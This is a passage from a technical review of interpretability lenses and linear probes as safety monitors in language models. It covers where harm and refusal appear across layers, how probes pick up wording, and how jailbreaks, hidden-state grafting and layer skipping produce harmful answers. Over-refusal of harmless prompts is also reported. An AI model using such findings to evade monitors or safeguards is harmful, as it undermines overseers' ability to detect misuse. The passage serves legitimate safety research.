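*The Jacobian lens*, an unsigned online tutorial, reports a similar ranking on another model. The Jacobian lens scored 0.78 on misspellings against 0.43 for the logit lens, and 0.53 on two-step facts against 0.26. Neither lens was of much use for rhymes, where the scores were 0.039 and 0.031.

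These scores support the depth ranges less directly than they may seem to. A concept counts as found if it appears at any layer, and most concepts are probably still present in late layers, where the logit lens works fairly well. The review makes this point in the Jacobian lens's favour, since the score hardly reflects that lens's advantage in the middle of the model. The logit lens may often be enough for someone who only wants to know whether a concept ever came up, and Gurnee and colleagues call it very useful in practice.

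A lens can also show the right word without finding the direction the model uses. In one test of this, the researchers removed the part of the hidden state along a lens's direction for the concept, then let the model continue and measured the change in its output. On the factual questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output about twice as much as removing either of the others. Some of this advantage comes from the method itself, because the Jacobian lens derives its directions from their average effect on the output.

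A second test is harder to explain that way, because the output has to change to one particular answer. Gurnee and colleagues measured the hidden state's components along two concepts' directions, swapped the two values, and left the rest of the state unchanged. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in a question about an animal's legs changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. In all three sizes of model tested, swaps along the Jacobian lens's directions produced the matching answer substantially more often than swaps along the other lenses' directions. They were still unreliable, and *J-Space* reports that 76 of 192 succeeded, or 101 at double strength, in a set that included replacing France with China in questions about capitals, languages and continents.

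The reviewer found the comparison persuasive but expects the lens to give many false positives, and recommends it more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. The reviewer also tried to replicate the results on Qwen3.6-27B, using a lens fitted on 25 prompts, with mixed success. The results for other languages and for misspellings replicated. On two-step facts, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, possibly because the questions were too easy. The tests on rhymes and arithmetic failed, which the reviewer suggests may be due to experimenter error or the weaker model.

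The lens at least takes little data and compute to build. A lens built from 10 prompts beat both alternatives on Sonnet 4.5, and more data helped only modestly. The reviewer's team used four prompts to build one for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, which took about an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

### Does the tuned lens read anything in early layers?

In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens predicted the model's output better than the logit lens did, as it is trained to. But the two lenses assigned nearly the same direction to each token, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the tuned lens's constant bias vector b_l, the difference between the two readouts almost vanished.

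The formula shows what this means. If the matrix A_l is close to the identity, the tuned lens's scores, leaving out normalisation, are

W_U (A_l h_l + b_l) ≈ W_U h_l + W_U b_l

The first term is the logit lens. The second is the same for every prompt, so the whole improvement comes from adding a fixed list of scores. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the tuned lens ignores its input at these depths. The readout still depends on the prompt through the first term, but that term was already unreadable. For a safety monitor, this is the bad case from the constructed example, where correcting only the constant part gave "comply" 95% for both harmful and harmless prompts.

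Nine months earlier, Gupta and colleagues had considered a related worry. They found that early tuned-lens readouts consist mostly of common words such as "the", but the lens might have learned to decode only those words because its training objective gives frequent tokens more weight. They checked this in three ways and concluded that the common words reflect what the early layers contain.

They first compared the average probability of each token in the tuned lens's readouts with its average in the model's final output. The two matched, while the logit lens gave frequent tokens far too little probability in early layers. The match shows that the tuned lens does not exaggerate common tokens overall. But a lens that ignored the prompt and always returned the model's average output would also pass this test perfectly.

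They also retrained the lens for Pythia-6.9B with the weight of "the" in the training objective reduced by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most common top token in early layers, so its frequency in training does not by itself explain why it ranks so high. The experiment can't show whether the word comes from the hidden state or from the bias, because the retrained lens still had a bias vector. Common tokens may well have similar rows in W_U, in which case a bias that raises "of" and "and" would also raise "the".

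Their remaining argument is that common words dominate only in the early layers, even though the training objective is the same for every layer. This suggests that early hidden states contain less information that the lens can use. But a lens with less usable information would also rely more on its bias, so the argument fits either account.

Gupta and colleagues' data count against the strongest version of the Anthropic claim, at least for Pythia. If the readout were completely constant, the top token after the first layer would be the same for every prompt, but about a quarter of the top tokens were outside the ten most common, and around a tenth were fairly rare. So something in the hidden state affects the readout, even if it is only the last word the model read. Removing the bias from the Pythia lenses, as Gurnee and colleagues did for Sonnet 4.5, would show how large this effect is.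 Until someone does that, a common word in an early tuned-lens readout is weak evidence about the prompt.

### The failed replication on GPT-2

The hobbyist who measured how much common words helped the logit lens on GPT-2 had set out to test the Jacobian lens. The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and better at only 1 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Even that one result is doubtful, because the ranks given for that layer are 221 for the Jacobian lens and 220 for the logit lens, and lower is better. The code seems sound, since it reproduced the logit lens exactly when J_l was set to the identity matrix, and the gradients passed a numerical check.

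The main test measured how high each lens ranked the token that GPT-2 itself would predict next. Gurnee and colleagues also found the Jacobian lens worst at this task, and only at this task. Through most of Sonnet 4.5's layers, its readouts were further from the model's next-token probabilities than even the logit lens's. They see this as a strength, because the lens is supposed to show what the model is working on, not what it will say next. So the GPT-2 result agrees with the paper on this measure. The GPT-2 tests could not contradict the paper's main claim, because they did not look for unspoken concepts such as Mars.

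A second test, which is harder to dismiss, measured how well each lens predicted the tokens up to five places ahead. This should suit the Jacobian lens, because it averages over later positions. In GPT-2 small, however, it was worse by 8 to 9 nats at every distance, so it gave those tokens probabilities thousands of times lower. In GPT-2 medium, the gap grew from 5.0 nats at the nearest position to 7.3 at the furthest. The hobbyist took this growth as a sign that larger models make things worse, but the gap was smaller than in GPT-2 small at every distance. The test also measured only how well the lenses predict upcoming tokens, which are not the same as the concepts a model uses to choose them.

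The result also depends heavily on how one builds the lens. Leaving the first 32 positions of each text out of the average improved the typical rank in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400. The first few tokens often have unusually large hidden states, which is also why the reviewer left out the first four. Leaving out early positions didn't fix the Jacobian lens's poor results on GPT-2, where the logit lens works unusually well. Models this small may also have few unspoken concepts to find.

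### Are the early layers empty?

Gurnee and colleagues leave open why their lens finds so little in the first third of Sonnet 4.5. The early layers may do only low-level work, such as identifying parts of speech, and hold nothing that would make sense as a word. Or the content may be there in a form that the lens can't read, because the average Jacobian has to approximate so many later layers. A better lens could give a safety monitor earlier warnings only in the second case.

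Fitting the lenses on more data is unlikely to help. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) fitted lenses of this kind to Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that accepts images and text, using between 1 and 1,000 prompts. The split between early and late layers was visible with a single prompt, and the early layers looked more alike as the number of prompts grew.

There are good mathematical reasons to doubt the lens. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses Stein's lemma, which states that a function's average slope equals the slope of its best-fitting straight line if the inputs follow a bell curve. Take f(h) = h³. If h follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, both slopes are 3. If h is always either 1 or −1, the average slope is still 3, but the best line through the two points has slope 1. So when hidden states don't follow a bell curve, the average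 Jacobian can be badly wrong as a summary of the later layers. There is a second error because the later layers are nonlinear, so even the best linear approximation can't match them exactly. Yan and colleagues found that both errors in Qwen3-8B were largest in early layers and shrank towards the output.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that real hidden states are so far from a bell curve that this can't explain why the lens works at all. They ask instead which directions survive the averaging. For a direction v of length 1, they show that

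length of J_l v = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

Here a(v) is the average size of the effect that a small change along v has on the final state. The other two factors, each between 0 and 1, measure how consistent the effect is across later positions (ρ_τ) and across different texts (ρ_c). If a direction raises the score of "refuse" by 3 in half of all texts and lowers it by 3 in the other half, a(v) is large but ρ_c is zero. The lens can't detect that direction, even though the model uses it in every text and a linear probe could find it easily. Ostrow and colleagues tested their theory on small artificial models, so it shows how content in early layers could be invisible to the lens, but not that Sonnet 4.5 has such content.

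*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), a study of models that run the same layers several times, adds that the lens can't show information that is present in a model but doesn't influence its output. An empty readout therefore doesn't prove that a concept is absent.

The most direct evidence comes from *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, a post on the Alignment Forum. The R-lens differs from the Jacobian lens only in how it computes the effects of small changes. Backpropagation multiplies many local derivatives together, and errors can build up over dozens of layers. The R-lens simplifies three steps:

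- It treats the number that normalisation divides by as a constant.
- Many models use an activation function that multiplies a number z by a factor between 0 and 1, and the factor depends on z. The R-lens treats this factor as a constant too.
- Where the model multiplies two signals together, ordinary derivatives in effect count the product twice, once for each signal. The R-lens gives each signal half.

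The model runs as before. With these changes, readouts in early layers contained far fewer meaningless tokens. At the word "sushi", in a question about the capital of the country sushi comes from, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, while the Jacobian lens first showed it at layer 14. At "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, while the Jacobian lens ranked it below 1,000. The R-lens did no better than the Jacobian lens in the smallest models, but its advantage grew with model size and was largest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters.

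The post concludes that early layers clearly contain content that a lens can turn into words. Since the R-lens no longer measures true derivatives, it might show words that play no part in the model's computation. To check, its developers removed each lens's directions for the intermediate concept from the first half of the layers while the models answered 30 factual questions. In all but two of the models, accuracy fell much further when they removed the R-lens's directions than when they removed those of the other lenses. This is good evidence that the models use the R-lens's directions, though the first half of a model includes some layers where the Jacobian lens already works.

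So the early layers of these open models contain some content that seemed missing only because of a fault in the lens. Nobody has yet published the same test for Sonnet 4.5. The published examples are also mostly facts about a single word, such as which country Verona is in. A model might retrieve such a fact as soon as it reads the word, or even store it in the word's input vector. Judging whether a request is harmful can require combining information from the whole prompt, which takes more layers.

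## Llama 2 and other chat models: harm is detectable before it can be decoded

Simple classifiers can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones after only a few layers, even where no lens gives readable words. In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) showed this in Llama 2 and other chat models, then decoded the models' hidden states with the logit lens. The early layers gave meaningless tokens, and words that pointed to a refusal appeared only about halfway through the layers. They conclude that a model recognises harm early and works out its response later. The evidence that the response forms late is fairly good, but later experiments suggest that much of the classifiers' accuracy at early layers comes from the wording of the prompts.

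### Classifiers and the lens in the same models

The harmful prompts came from the public benchmarks AdvBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus write 250 harmless questions each. They drew 500 samples and kept 30% of them for testing. The models came from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Vicuna and Falcon families and had between 7 and 70 billion parameters. They included both chat models and base models, which are trained to predict text but not to refuse requests.

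For each prompt, they recorded the hidden state after every layer at the last position, where the model predicts the first word of its reply. They then trained two classifiers on each layer's hidden states. One was a linear support vector machine (SVM), a linear probe that separates two groups with the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. The other was a small neural network with 100 units, which can also learn curved boundaries.

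Before the first layer, both classifiers' accuracy was close to chance. In both base and chat models, it approached 80% after one layer and exceeded 95% a few layers later. A harder test had three categories: harmless prompts, plain harmful prompts and jailbreaks. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the SVM scored 31% before the first layer (chance is 33%), 85% after one layer and 98% after three.

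How early harm can be detected depends partly on the classifier. In the first version of Mistral 7B, the small neural network scored 98% after one layer, while the SVM scored 39% and took four layers to reach 98%.

A chat model's prompt always ends with the same formatting token, so before the first layer, the last position has the same vector for every prompt. No classifier could separate identical vectors, however much it overfitted. The poor result before the first layer therefore doesn't show that Zhou and colleagues' classifiers don't overfit, though they take it as proof.

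The jump after one layer is also less impressive than it looks, because the classifier could be using something close to a word count. At that point, the last position holds its starting vector plus a weighted mix of the vectors for the prompt's individual words, processed by one small network. No layer has yet combined those words into phrases.

### Refusal words appear in the middle layers

Decoding the first few layers gave nothing readable. In the 32-layer Llama 2 chat model, recognisable words emerged at about layers 16 to 24. These words indicate how a reply is likely to begin, though Zhou and colleagues label them positive or negative emotions. Their positive list includes "Sure", "certainly", "delighted" and "steps", and their negative list includes "sorry", "cannot", "unfortunately" and "illegal". The last layers then turned these rough predictions into the first token of an answer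 or a refusal.

Base models did not show this split. Halfway through the Llama 2 base model, the lens gave formatting words such as "answer" for both harmful and harmless prompts. The classifiers had separated the two kinds of prompt as well in base models as in chat models, so the difference in decoded words must come from the later training that teaches a model to refuse.

There are two likely reasons why the decoded words appear in much later layers than those where classifiers first succeed. First, Zhou and colleagues used only the plain logit lens, which can miss an early signal that a probe finds, as in the constructed example of a harmful prompt that decoded to nothing. Second, a delay would remain even with a perfect lens, because the output step at this position scores candidates for the first word of the reply. The model may encode that a prompt is about poison long before "sorry"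 becomes the top candidate.

### Measuring how consistent the words are

To compare models, Zhou and colleagues defined Top-K Intermediate Consistency, which measures how often the same tokens top the readouts for different prompts. For each of N prompts, take the K highest-ranked tokens at layer l. Let f_l(t) be the number of prompts for which token t is among them, and let T_l be the K tokens with the highest counts. The consistency is then

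C_l = (1/K) × sum over the tokens t in T_l of f_l(t) / N

Suppose K is 2 and there are four prompts. The top two tokens are "sorry" and "cannot" for the first two prompts, "sorry" and "warning" for the third, and "cannot" and "illegal" for the fourth. "Sorry" and "cannot" each appear for three of the four prompts, so the consistency is 0.75. If all eight tokens were different, it would be 0.25.

The measure does not account for what the tokens mean. A layer that returned the same two meaningless fragments for every prompt would score a perfect 1, so the measure is only meaningful in layers where someone has checked that the words are readable.

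Zhou and colleagues set K to 5 and averaged the consistency for plain harmful prompts over eight middle layers. They compared this average with the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model fully answered, as rated by GPT-4. The last column below comes from an experiment that changed the models' hidden states.

| Chat model | Consistency | Success of plain harmful prompts | Success of jailbreaks | Success of plain prompts after grafting |
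|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.66 | 0% | 5% | 2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.81 | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.54 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 24% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.25 | 11% | 65% | 79% |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.36 | 5% | 48% | 73% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 0.41 | 39% | 73% | 82% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 0.48 | 7% | 68% | 40% |

Across the seven models, the correlation between consistency and attack success was −0.516 for plain harmful prompts and −0.810 for jailbreaks, so models with more consistent readouts tended to be safer. But with only seven models, a correlation must exceed about 0.75 in magnitude to be significant at the 5% level, and the result for plain prompts falls well short of that.

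Even the stronger correlation mostly reflects a difference between Meta's chat models and the rest. All three Llama models have higher consistency and far lower jailbreak success than the other four, but the pattern doesn't hold within either group. Llama 3 8B has the lowest consistency of the Llama models and the lowest jailbreak success, while Mistral v0.1 has higher consistency than either Vicuna model and was jailbroken more often than both. Meta's safety training could have produced both the uniform refusals and the resistance to jailbreaks, without one causing the other.

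### Replacing the hidden state

The grafting experiment tests cause and effect more directly. Zhou and colleagues ran five harmless prompts and averaged their hidden states at the last token position, about 70% of the way through the model's layers. They then replaced a harmful prompt's hidden state with this average, only while the model was producing the first token of its reply. In Vicuna 7B, the success rate of plain harmful prompts rose from 11% to 79%, higher than the rate for jailbreaks. The Llama 2 models still refused almost everything.

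So in most of these models, the hidden state at that depth strongly affects whether the model refuses. The experiment doesn't show that the decoded words matter, because grafting replaces the entire vector, not just the part that the lens decodes as "sorry". *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) found that running or skipping a single later layer could change whether Llama 3 8B answered safely, even when harmful intent was already detectable in earlier layers.

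Zhou and colleagues believe that jailbreaks work in a similar way. Their classifiers still recognised jailbreak prompts in the early layers, but the words decoded from the middle layers became mixed, and in Vicuna 7B they turned into "Step" and "Sure". They infer that a jailbreak leaves the early judgement of harm intact but breaks its link to a refusal. The classifiers' accuracy in the early layers is weak support for this, because some jailbreaks are easy to recognise by their form. One of the methods, GCG, adds an algorithmically optimised string of tokens that often looks like gibberish. A classifier can learn to detect the gibberish without any information about harm.

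### Telling GPT-4's questions from Claude's

The harmful prompts came from benchmarks and the harmless ones were written by GPT-4 and Claude, so the two sets could also differ in style, length, topic and vocabulary. In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues show how much this could matter. They trained the same classifiers to tell GPT-4's harmless questions from Claude's. Averaged over the layers, accuracy was between 94% and 97% in all seven models, about as high as for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

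When they assigned the labels at random instead, accuracy was near 50% in most cases and never averaged above 68%, so the classifiers were detecting a real difference between the two writers, though the topics were very similar. Claude's questions were longer, averaging 14 tokens against 10, but Zhou and colleagues couldn't confirm that length explained the result. The difference had nothing to do with ethics, so the 95% accuracy on harmful prompts is poor evidence that base models have learned ethical concepts.

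Results in another appendix suggest that harm is a less prominent feature in base models than in chat models. Zhou and colleagues used t-SNE, which maps hidden states by placing similar ones close together, without using labels for which prompts are harmful. In most chat models, harmful and harmless prompts formed clearly separate groups after eight or nine layers. In base models, the two kinds of prompt never separated well on the map, though a trained classifier can still detect a faint difference.

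### What happens when the wording changes

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) investigated what such classifiers learn. They trained SVMs on the hidden state at the last position, mostly from the last layer, in seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen chat models. Accuracy was almost always above 98% on new prompts from the datasets used for training, but fell sharply on harmful prompts from other datasets. A classifier for Llama 3.1 8B trained on one collection of harmful questions scored 99.5% on that collection and a set of ordinary instructions, but recognised only 42% of the prompts in AdvBench and 29% of those in HarmBench. A classifier for the 70-billion-parameter version, trained on a different collection, recognised less than 1% of the prompts in either.

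They followed this up with four controls:

- **Word counts.** A naive Bayes classifier, which uses only how often words and short phrases occur, scored between 84% and 100% on the original datasets, usually above 95%.
- **Harmless rewrites.** GPT-4o replaced the harmful parts of each prompt and kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The SVMs still labelled between 63% and 92% of these prompts harmful.
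- **Rephrased rewrites.** GPT-4o then reworded the harmless versions so that they no longer followed the original sentence patterns. The SVMs now correctly labelled between 83% and 100% of them harmless.
- **Alarming words.** On harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program), false alarms ranged from 40% to 80%.

Together, the controls suggest that the classifiers relied on typical phrasing and trigger words. But the harmless rewrites are an imperfect test. GPT-4o was instructed to use words that resembled the originals, for example by turning "launder money" into "lauder clothes". Prompts like that are strange, and a classifier might misclassify them for that reason alone.

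The collapse on new datasets may also be less severe than it looks. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy at a fixed threshold, which can be low even when the classifier ranks every harmful prompt above every harmless one. Suppose the threshold is 0, and on a new dataset every harmful prompt scores −1 and every harmless one −4. The classifier misses all the harmful prompts, yet its AUROC is 1. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) later reported a partial example of this. A threshold that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in one benchmark caught only 19% to 34% in another, although the AUROC there was between 0.67 and 0.84. Resetting the threshold would therefore recover some of the lost performance, but an AUROC in that range is still too low for a reliable monitor.

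*The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) reports a smaller but still serious drop in accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B, from about 90% on test prompts to 60–65% on other data.

Changing the layer did not solve the problem, as Wang and colleagues found when they repeated their AdvBench test at three depths.

| Chat model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
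| Gemma 3 4B | 24% | 38% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23% | 32% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 33% | 46% | 43% |

The first layer did worst on unfamiliar prompts in every model, even though its accuracy on familiar data was between 94% and 98%. A shallow layer can therefore score nearly as well as a deep one on familiar data but miss more harmful prompts in a new dataset. Base models did about as well as chat models on unfamiliar prompts, so training a model to refuse didn't give the classifiers a better signal.

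When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether prompts were safe, the models answered correctly for at least 96% of both the harmful and the harmless prompts. This shows that the models can recognise harm when asked, but not that the information is available in an early layer when they aren't asked, because asking may change the hidden state. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction to classify the input, then read the hidden state at the end of that instruction. This raised the probe's average AUROC by 0.04 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.03 in Gemma 4 12B on datasets it had not seen in training. The meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign", so David and Fomin don't claim that the probe detects true harmfulness.

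### Prompts that share the same alarming words

A fairer test uses harmful and harmless prompts that look alike. The XSTest benchmark pairs questions like "How can I kill a Python process?" with "How can I kill a person?". Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and always tested them on types of question that were missing from the training data. The probes reached an AUROC between 0.88 and 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best classifier that used only the text, so they picked up something beyond individual words.

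This supports part of Zhou and colleagues' claim, since base models have had no training to refuse. But the probes that beat the text mostly used middle or later layers, typically between 56% and 85% of the way through the model. That is far deeper than the three or four layers that were enough for Zhou and colleagues.

The advantage was also smaller on OR-Bench, a set of prompts by other authors, where the probes scored between 0.67 and 0.84 and the text-only classifier scored 0.64. At their default threshold, the probes flagged between 29% and 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so a test that used only those as harmless examples would not have revealed this problem.

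In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) trained probes on four models with up to 4 billion parameters to recognise social media posts about self-harm. Performance peaked even later, always at the last or second-to-last layer. On the harder of two datasets, the best AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.82, and many errors involved figurative language or posts that raised awareness of mental health. Both kinds of post in that dataset came from the same collection, so differences in source could help the probes less than in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. The direction that separated the posts changed so much with depth that the early and late directions were nearly at right angles.

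Some studies do detect harm well from early layers. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.9 from early layers alone, though this is hard to interpret without a text-only classifier for comparison. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) found that a probe at the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B could almost perfectly distinguish correct refusals of harmful requests from mistaken refusals of harmless ones. They warn that the two sets of prompts came from different datasets and used different words, so the probe may have picked up wording rather than anything the model had worked out. A probe for whether the model would wrongly refuse a harmless request improved more gradually and peaked in the middle layers.

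### Harm and refusal sit at different positions

Even when a model represents harm, decoding the last position may show something else. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models. They compared the last token of the user's request with the last of the formatting tokens that follow it, focusing on cases where the model wrongly accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one.

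When the model accepted a harmful prompt, its hidden states at the end of the request mostly resembled those for other harmful prompts, but at the end of the formatting tokens they resembled those for harmless prompts that the model accepts. So the hidden states mainly reflect harm at the first position and refusal at the second. Removing the formatting tokens cut Llama 3's refusals of harmful requests from 96% to 59%, which suggests that the model forms much of its refusal at those tokens.

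Zhao and colleagues also showed that the two directions have different effects. After a harmless request, they added a question such as whether the request could cause harm, which the model normally answers with "No". Pushing the hidden state along the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly". Pushing it along the refusal direction tended to leave the answer at "No", which is also how a refusal might start. These results are better evidence than a probe's accuracy because they show that the harm direction affects the model's own judgement.

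Zhou and colleagues read only the last position, where refusal dominates. A monitor that finds words like "sorry" there therefore has evidence that the model is about to refuse, not that the request is harmful. Those words may be missing in the most important case, when the model is about to answer a harmful request. In Llama 2, the strong refusal signal at this position didn't appear until the later layers, which fits how late the refusal words appeared. In Llama 3 and Qwen2, the signal began in early layers.

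Harm may not be readable at the end of the request either. Tsatsos averaged the hidden states over the last eight tokens of each prompt, with no formatting tokens, and decoded the direction that separated harmful from harmless XSTest prompts. In Qwen2.5 14B, the top tokens included "anonymous", "rape" and "contraception", which are topics in the prompts. Qwen2.5 32B gave "dispose" and "Anonymous", and the other two models gave only fragments. None of the models gave a refusal word. Tsatsos treats this as exploratory, but it suggests that a direction can be good at detecting harm and still decode only to topics or to nothing readable, even well past the early layers.

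### Training can remove the refusal words

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, give a clear case in which the readable signal disappeared even though the underlying difference remained. They trained models to resist jailbreaks by having them write out the intent behind a request before responding. They applied the logit lens to Llama 3.1 8B before and after this training, using harmful prompts from JailbreakBench and ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, and listed the most common top tokens at each layer.

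Before the training, harmful prompts and ordinary instructions were easy to tell apart by their decoded tokens. Harmful prompts decoded to "cannot" and, in later layers, to "I", as in "I cannot help you". Ordinary instructions most often decoded to "Here", as in "Here are the steps". After the training, both decoded to tokens such as "first", "the" and "to", which typically open a statement of intent. The model now writes such a statement whether or not the request is harmful.

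Yeo and colleagues also applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to layers 9 to 14. The harmful and harmless prompts still formed clearly separate groups, though they came from different datasets, so wording could account for some of the separation. But a monitor that looked for "cannot" would have stopped working after training meant to make the model safer. The same could happen in any model that reasons before it answers, because the first word it writes is weak evidence of whether it will refuse.

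## Safety-tuned models answering with later layers removed

A monitor that finds harmful content in a middle layer still has to predict how the model will respond. Researchers can test how much the later layers affect the model's answers by removing or skipping them. Their results suggest that a middle layer can show fairly reliably that a request is harmful, but is a poor guide to whether the model will refuse it.

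### Answers that start from the first five layers

In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind on the 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. They used AdvBench prompts, told the models to be helpful and not harmful, and kept only the prompts that each model refused, 169 for Llama 2 and 157 for Vicuna. They then took the hidden state at the end of the prompt after one of the first five layers and moved it to the end of the model, skipping the layers in between. They used this shortcut only for the first token of each answer, which was in effect the top token of a logit-lens readout, and the complete model generated the rest.

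Three raters from a pool of 1,933 labelled each answer as safe, harmful or not informative. Both models gave harmful answers more often than at full depth, especially Vicuna, and both also gave more uninformative ones. Ghandeharioun and colleagues show the rates for each layer in a bar chart without exact figures.

Both increases probably have the same cause. A refusal usually starts with a word such as "Sorry" or "I", but a very early layer rarely produces either that or any other sensible first word, so the model has to continue from a fragment. Sometimes it then answers the request, and sometimes it writes nonsense. It can also still refuse, as in an example from the instructions for raters where the answer begins with "publicly", as if finishing the user's sentence, and then turns into a refusal. The method therefore exposes more harmful text but makes answers less fluent.

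### Where the harmful text came from

Ghandeharioun and colleagues conclude that harmful information is often still present in the early layers even when the model's answer is safe. Their experiment doesn't show this, because the early layer supplied only the first token and the complete model wrote the rest, so the harmful information could have come from any layer. The experiment also had no control in which answers started with a random token, which would have shown whether the early hidden state contributed anything.

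They kept only prompts that drew refusals, so nearly all the answers at full depth were safe, and any disturbance to the model could only make the answers look less safe. The raters also often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.324 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This may be partly because they had to label an answer harmful even if it only seemed likely to become harmful later.

The same paper gives exact rates for a second test, which used deeper layers of the Llama 2 13B chat model and 100 prompts that another model had reworded to sound less harmful. With all its layers, the model answered or showed willingness to answer 39% of the prompts, including most of the roughly one in ten that had become harmless in the rewording. Starting from the best single layer raised this to 40%, a difference of one prompt.

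Ghandeharioun and colleagues put more weight on their finding that about 55% of the prompts got an answer from at least one of the layers they tested after layer 13. They take this as a sign that different layers contain safeguards against different requests. But they tested 13 such layers, so each prompt had 13 chances to get an answer. If each attempt had an independent 2.3% chance of turning a refusal into an answer, the share of prompts answered would also rise from 39% to 55%, without any layer having its own safeguard.

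There is better evidence that models retain what they refuse to say. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reports that linear probes could recover a lot of information that models had at first refused to give. For example, a probe could predict what a jailbroken model would say about a country's average IQ, with a correlation above 0.8. Some probes trained on base models also worked on the chat versions, so training a model to refuse doesn't necessarily erase the content. Detecting such content therefore shows that the model could say it, but the model may still refuse.

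### Skipping layers in Llama 3

Li and Harris compared the full 32-layer Llama 3 8B chat model with several faster versions that skip layers. FlexiDepth and DiffSkip select which computations to skip for each token, while LaCo and ShortGPT permanently reduce the model to 24 layers. XSTest here measures how often a model refuses harmless questions, and the loops are repetitive answers to jailbreaks.

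| Version of Llama 3 8B | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Harmful answers, jailbreaks | Refusals, XSTest | Loops | School maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete model | 4% | 8% | 4% | 0% | 70% |
| FlexiDepth | 12% | 42% | 12% | 4% | 66% |
| DiffSkip | 12% | 31% | 12% | 92% | 63% |
| LaCo | 21% | 42% | 46% | 89% | 3% |
| ShortGPT | 70% | 60% | 77% | 98% | 2% |

Models pruned with LaCo and ShortGPT gave many more harmful answers than the complete model, but they also refused far more harmless questions, usually got stuck in loops and could solve hardly any maths problems. This looks like general damage rather than hidden intentions being revealed. An automated judge labelled the answers, and it may have marked some as harmful that were too garbled to help anyone.

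FlexiDepth is more informative because it still works well. It skips layers only in the second half of the model, so for a given prompt the hidden states after layer 16 should be the same as in the complete model. Yet the rate of harmful answers to jailbreaks rose from 8% to 42%. A monitor that reads layer 16 would give the same readings for both models, although one is about five times as likely to comply with a jailbreak.

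Most of this difference arises while the model reads the prompt. When Li and Harris restored all of FlexiDepth's skipped layers only at that stage, harmful answers to jailbreaks fell to 10%. Restoring them only while the model wrote its answer left the rate at 36%. But restoring them during prompt reading also raised refusals on XSTest from 12% to 28%, so part of the drop came from the model becoming readier to refuse anything that sounded harmful.

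Which layers the model runs matters more than how many. In a separate test that restored one layer at a time while the model read the prompt, restoring some layers cut harmful answers from 50% to 22%, while restoring others made no difference. Li and Harris's method, SafeDepth, uses the safety of complete answers to learn which layers to skip. It lowered the rate of harmful answers to jailbreaks to 30%, still well above the complete model's 8%.

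### The same danger reading with opposite answers

Li and Harris also tested directly whether recognising harm leads to a refusal. They trained a linear probe on each layer's hidden state at the last token of the prompt. At layer 16, halfway through the model, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.946 on new prompts. At layer 20, 62 of 200 harmful prompts had a positive danger score but still received a harmful answer.

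Li and Harris don't make clear whether the model was running all its layers when it produced those 62 answers. It probably wasn't, because 62 out of 200 is 31%, and the complete model gave harmful answers to at most 9% of the prompts in any of the five benchmarks. They also don't say how many of the 200 prompts led to a harmful answer. If there were 70, the probe flagged 89% of them in advance, but if there were 120, it flagged about half.

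To test cause and effect, they changed only whether the model ran one particular later layer while reading the prompt. They counted a change only if two automated judges agreed on it. The model had refused in 176 combinations of a prompt and a layer. Skipping the layer led to a harmful answer in 6 of these and left the refusal in place in the other 170. In one further case, running a layer that the model had skipped turned a harmful answer into a refusal.

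One of the six was a request for a fake news report about a disaster. The probe at layer 16 gave it a danger score of +7.79, far above the threshold of zero. The model normally refused the request, but it wrote the report when the later layer was skipped. That layer comes after layer 16, so the danger score was the same both times and can't have determined the answer on its own. Only about 3% of the refusals tested were reversed this way, and several of those reversals may involve the same prompt.

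In an ordinary model that always runs every layer, the hidden states at layer 16 already fix the probabilities for the first word of the answer, because the remaining layers always do the same computation. A probe trained to predict refusals might therefore forecast the answer better than one trained to detect harm, since the later layers can also respond to other properties of the hidden states.

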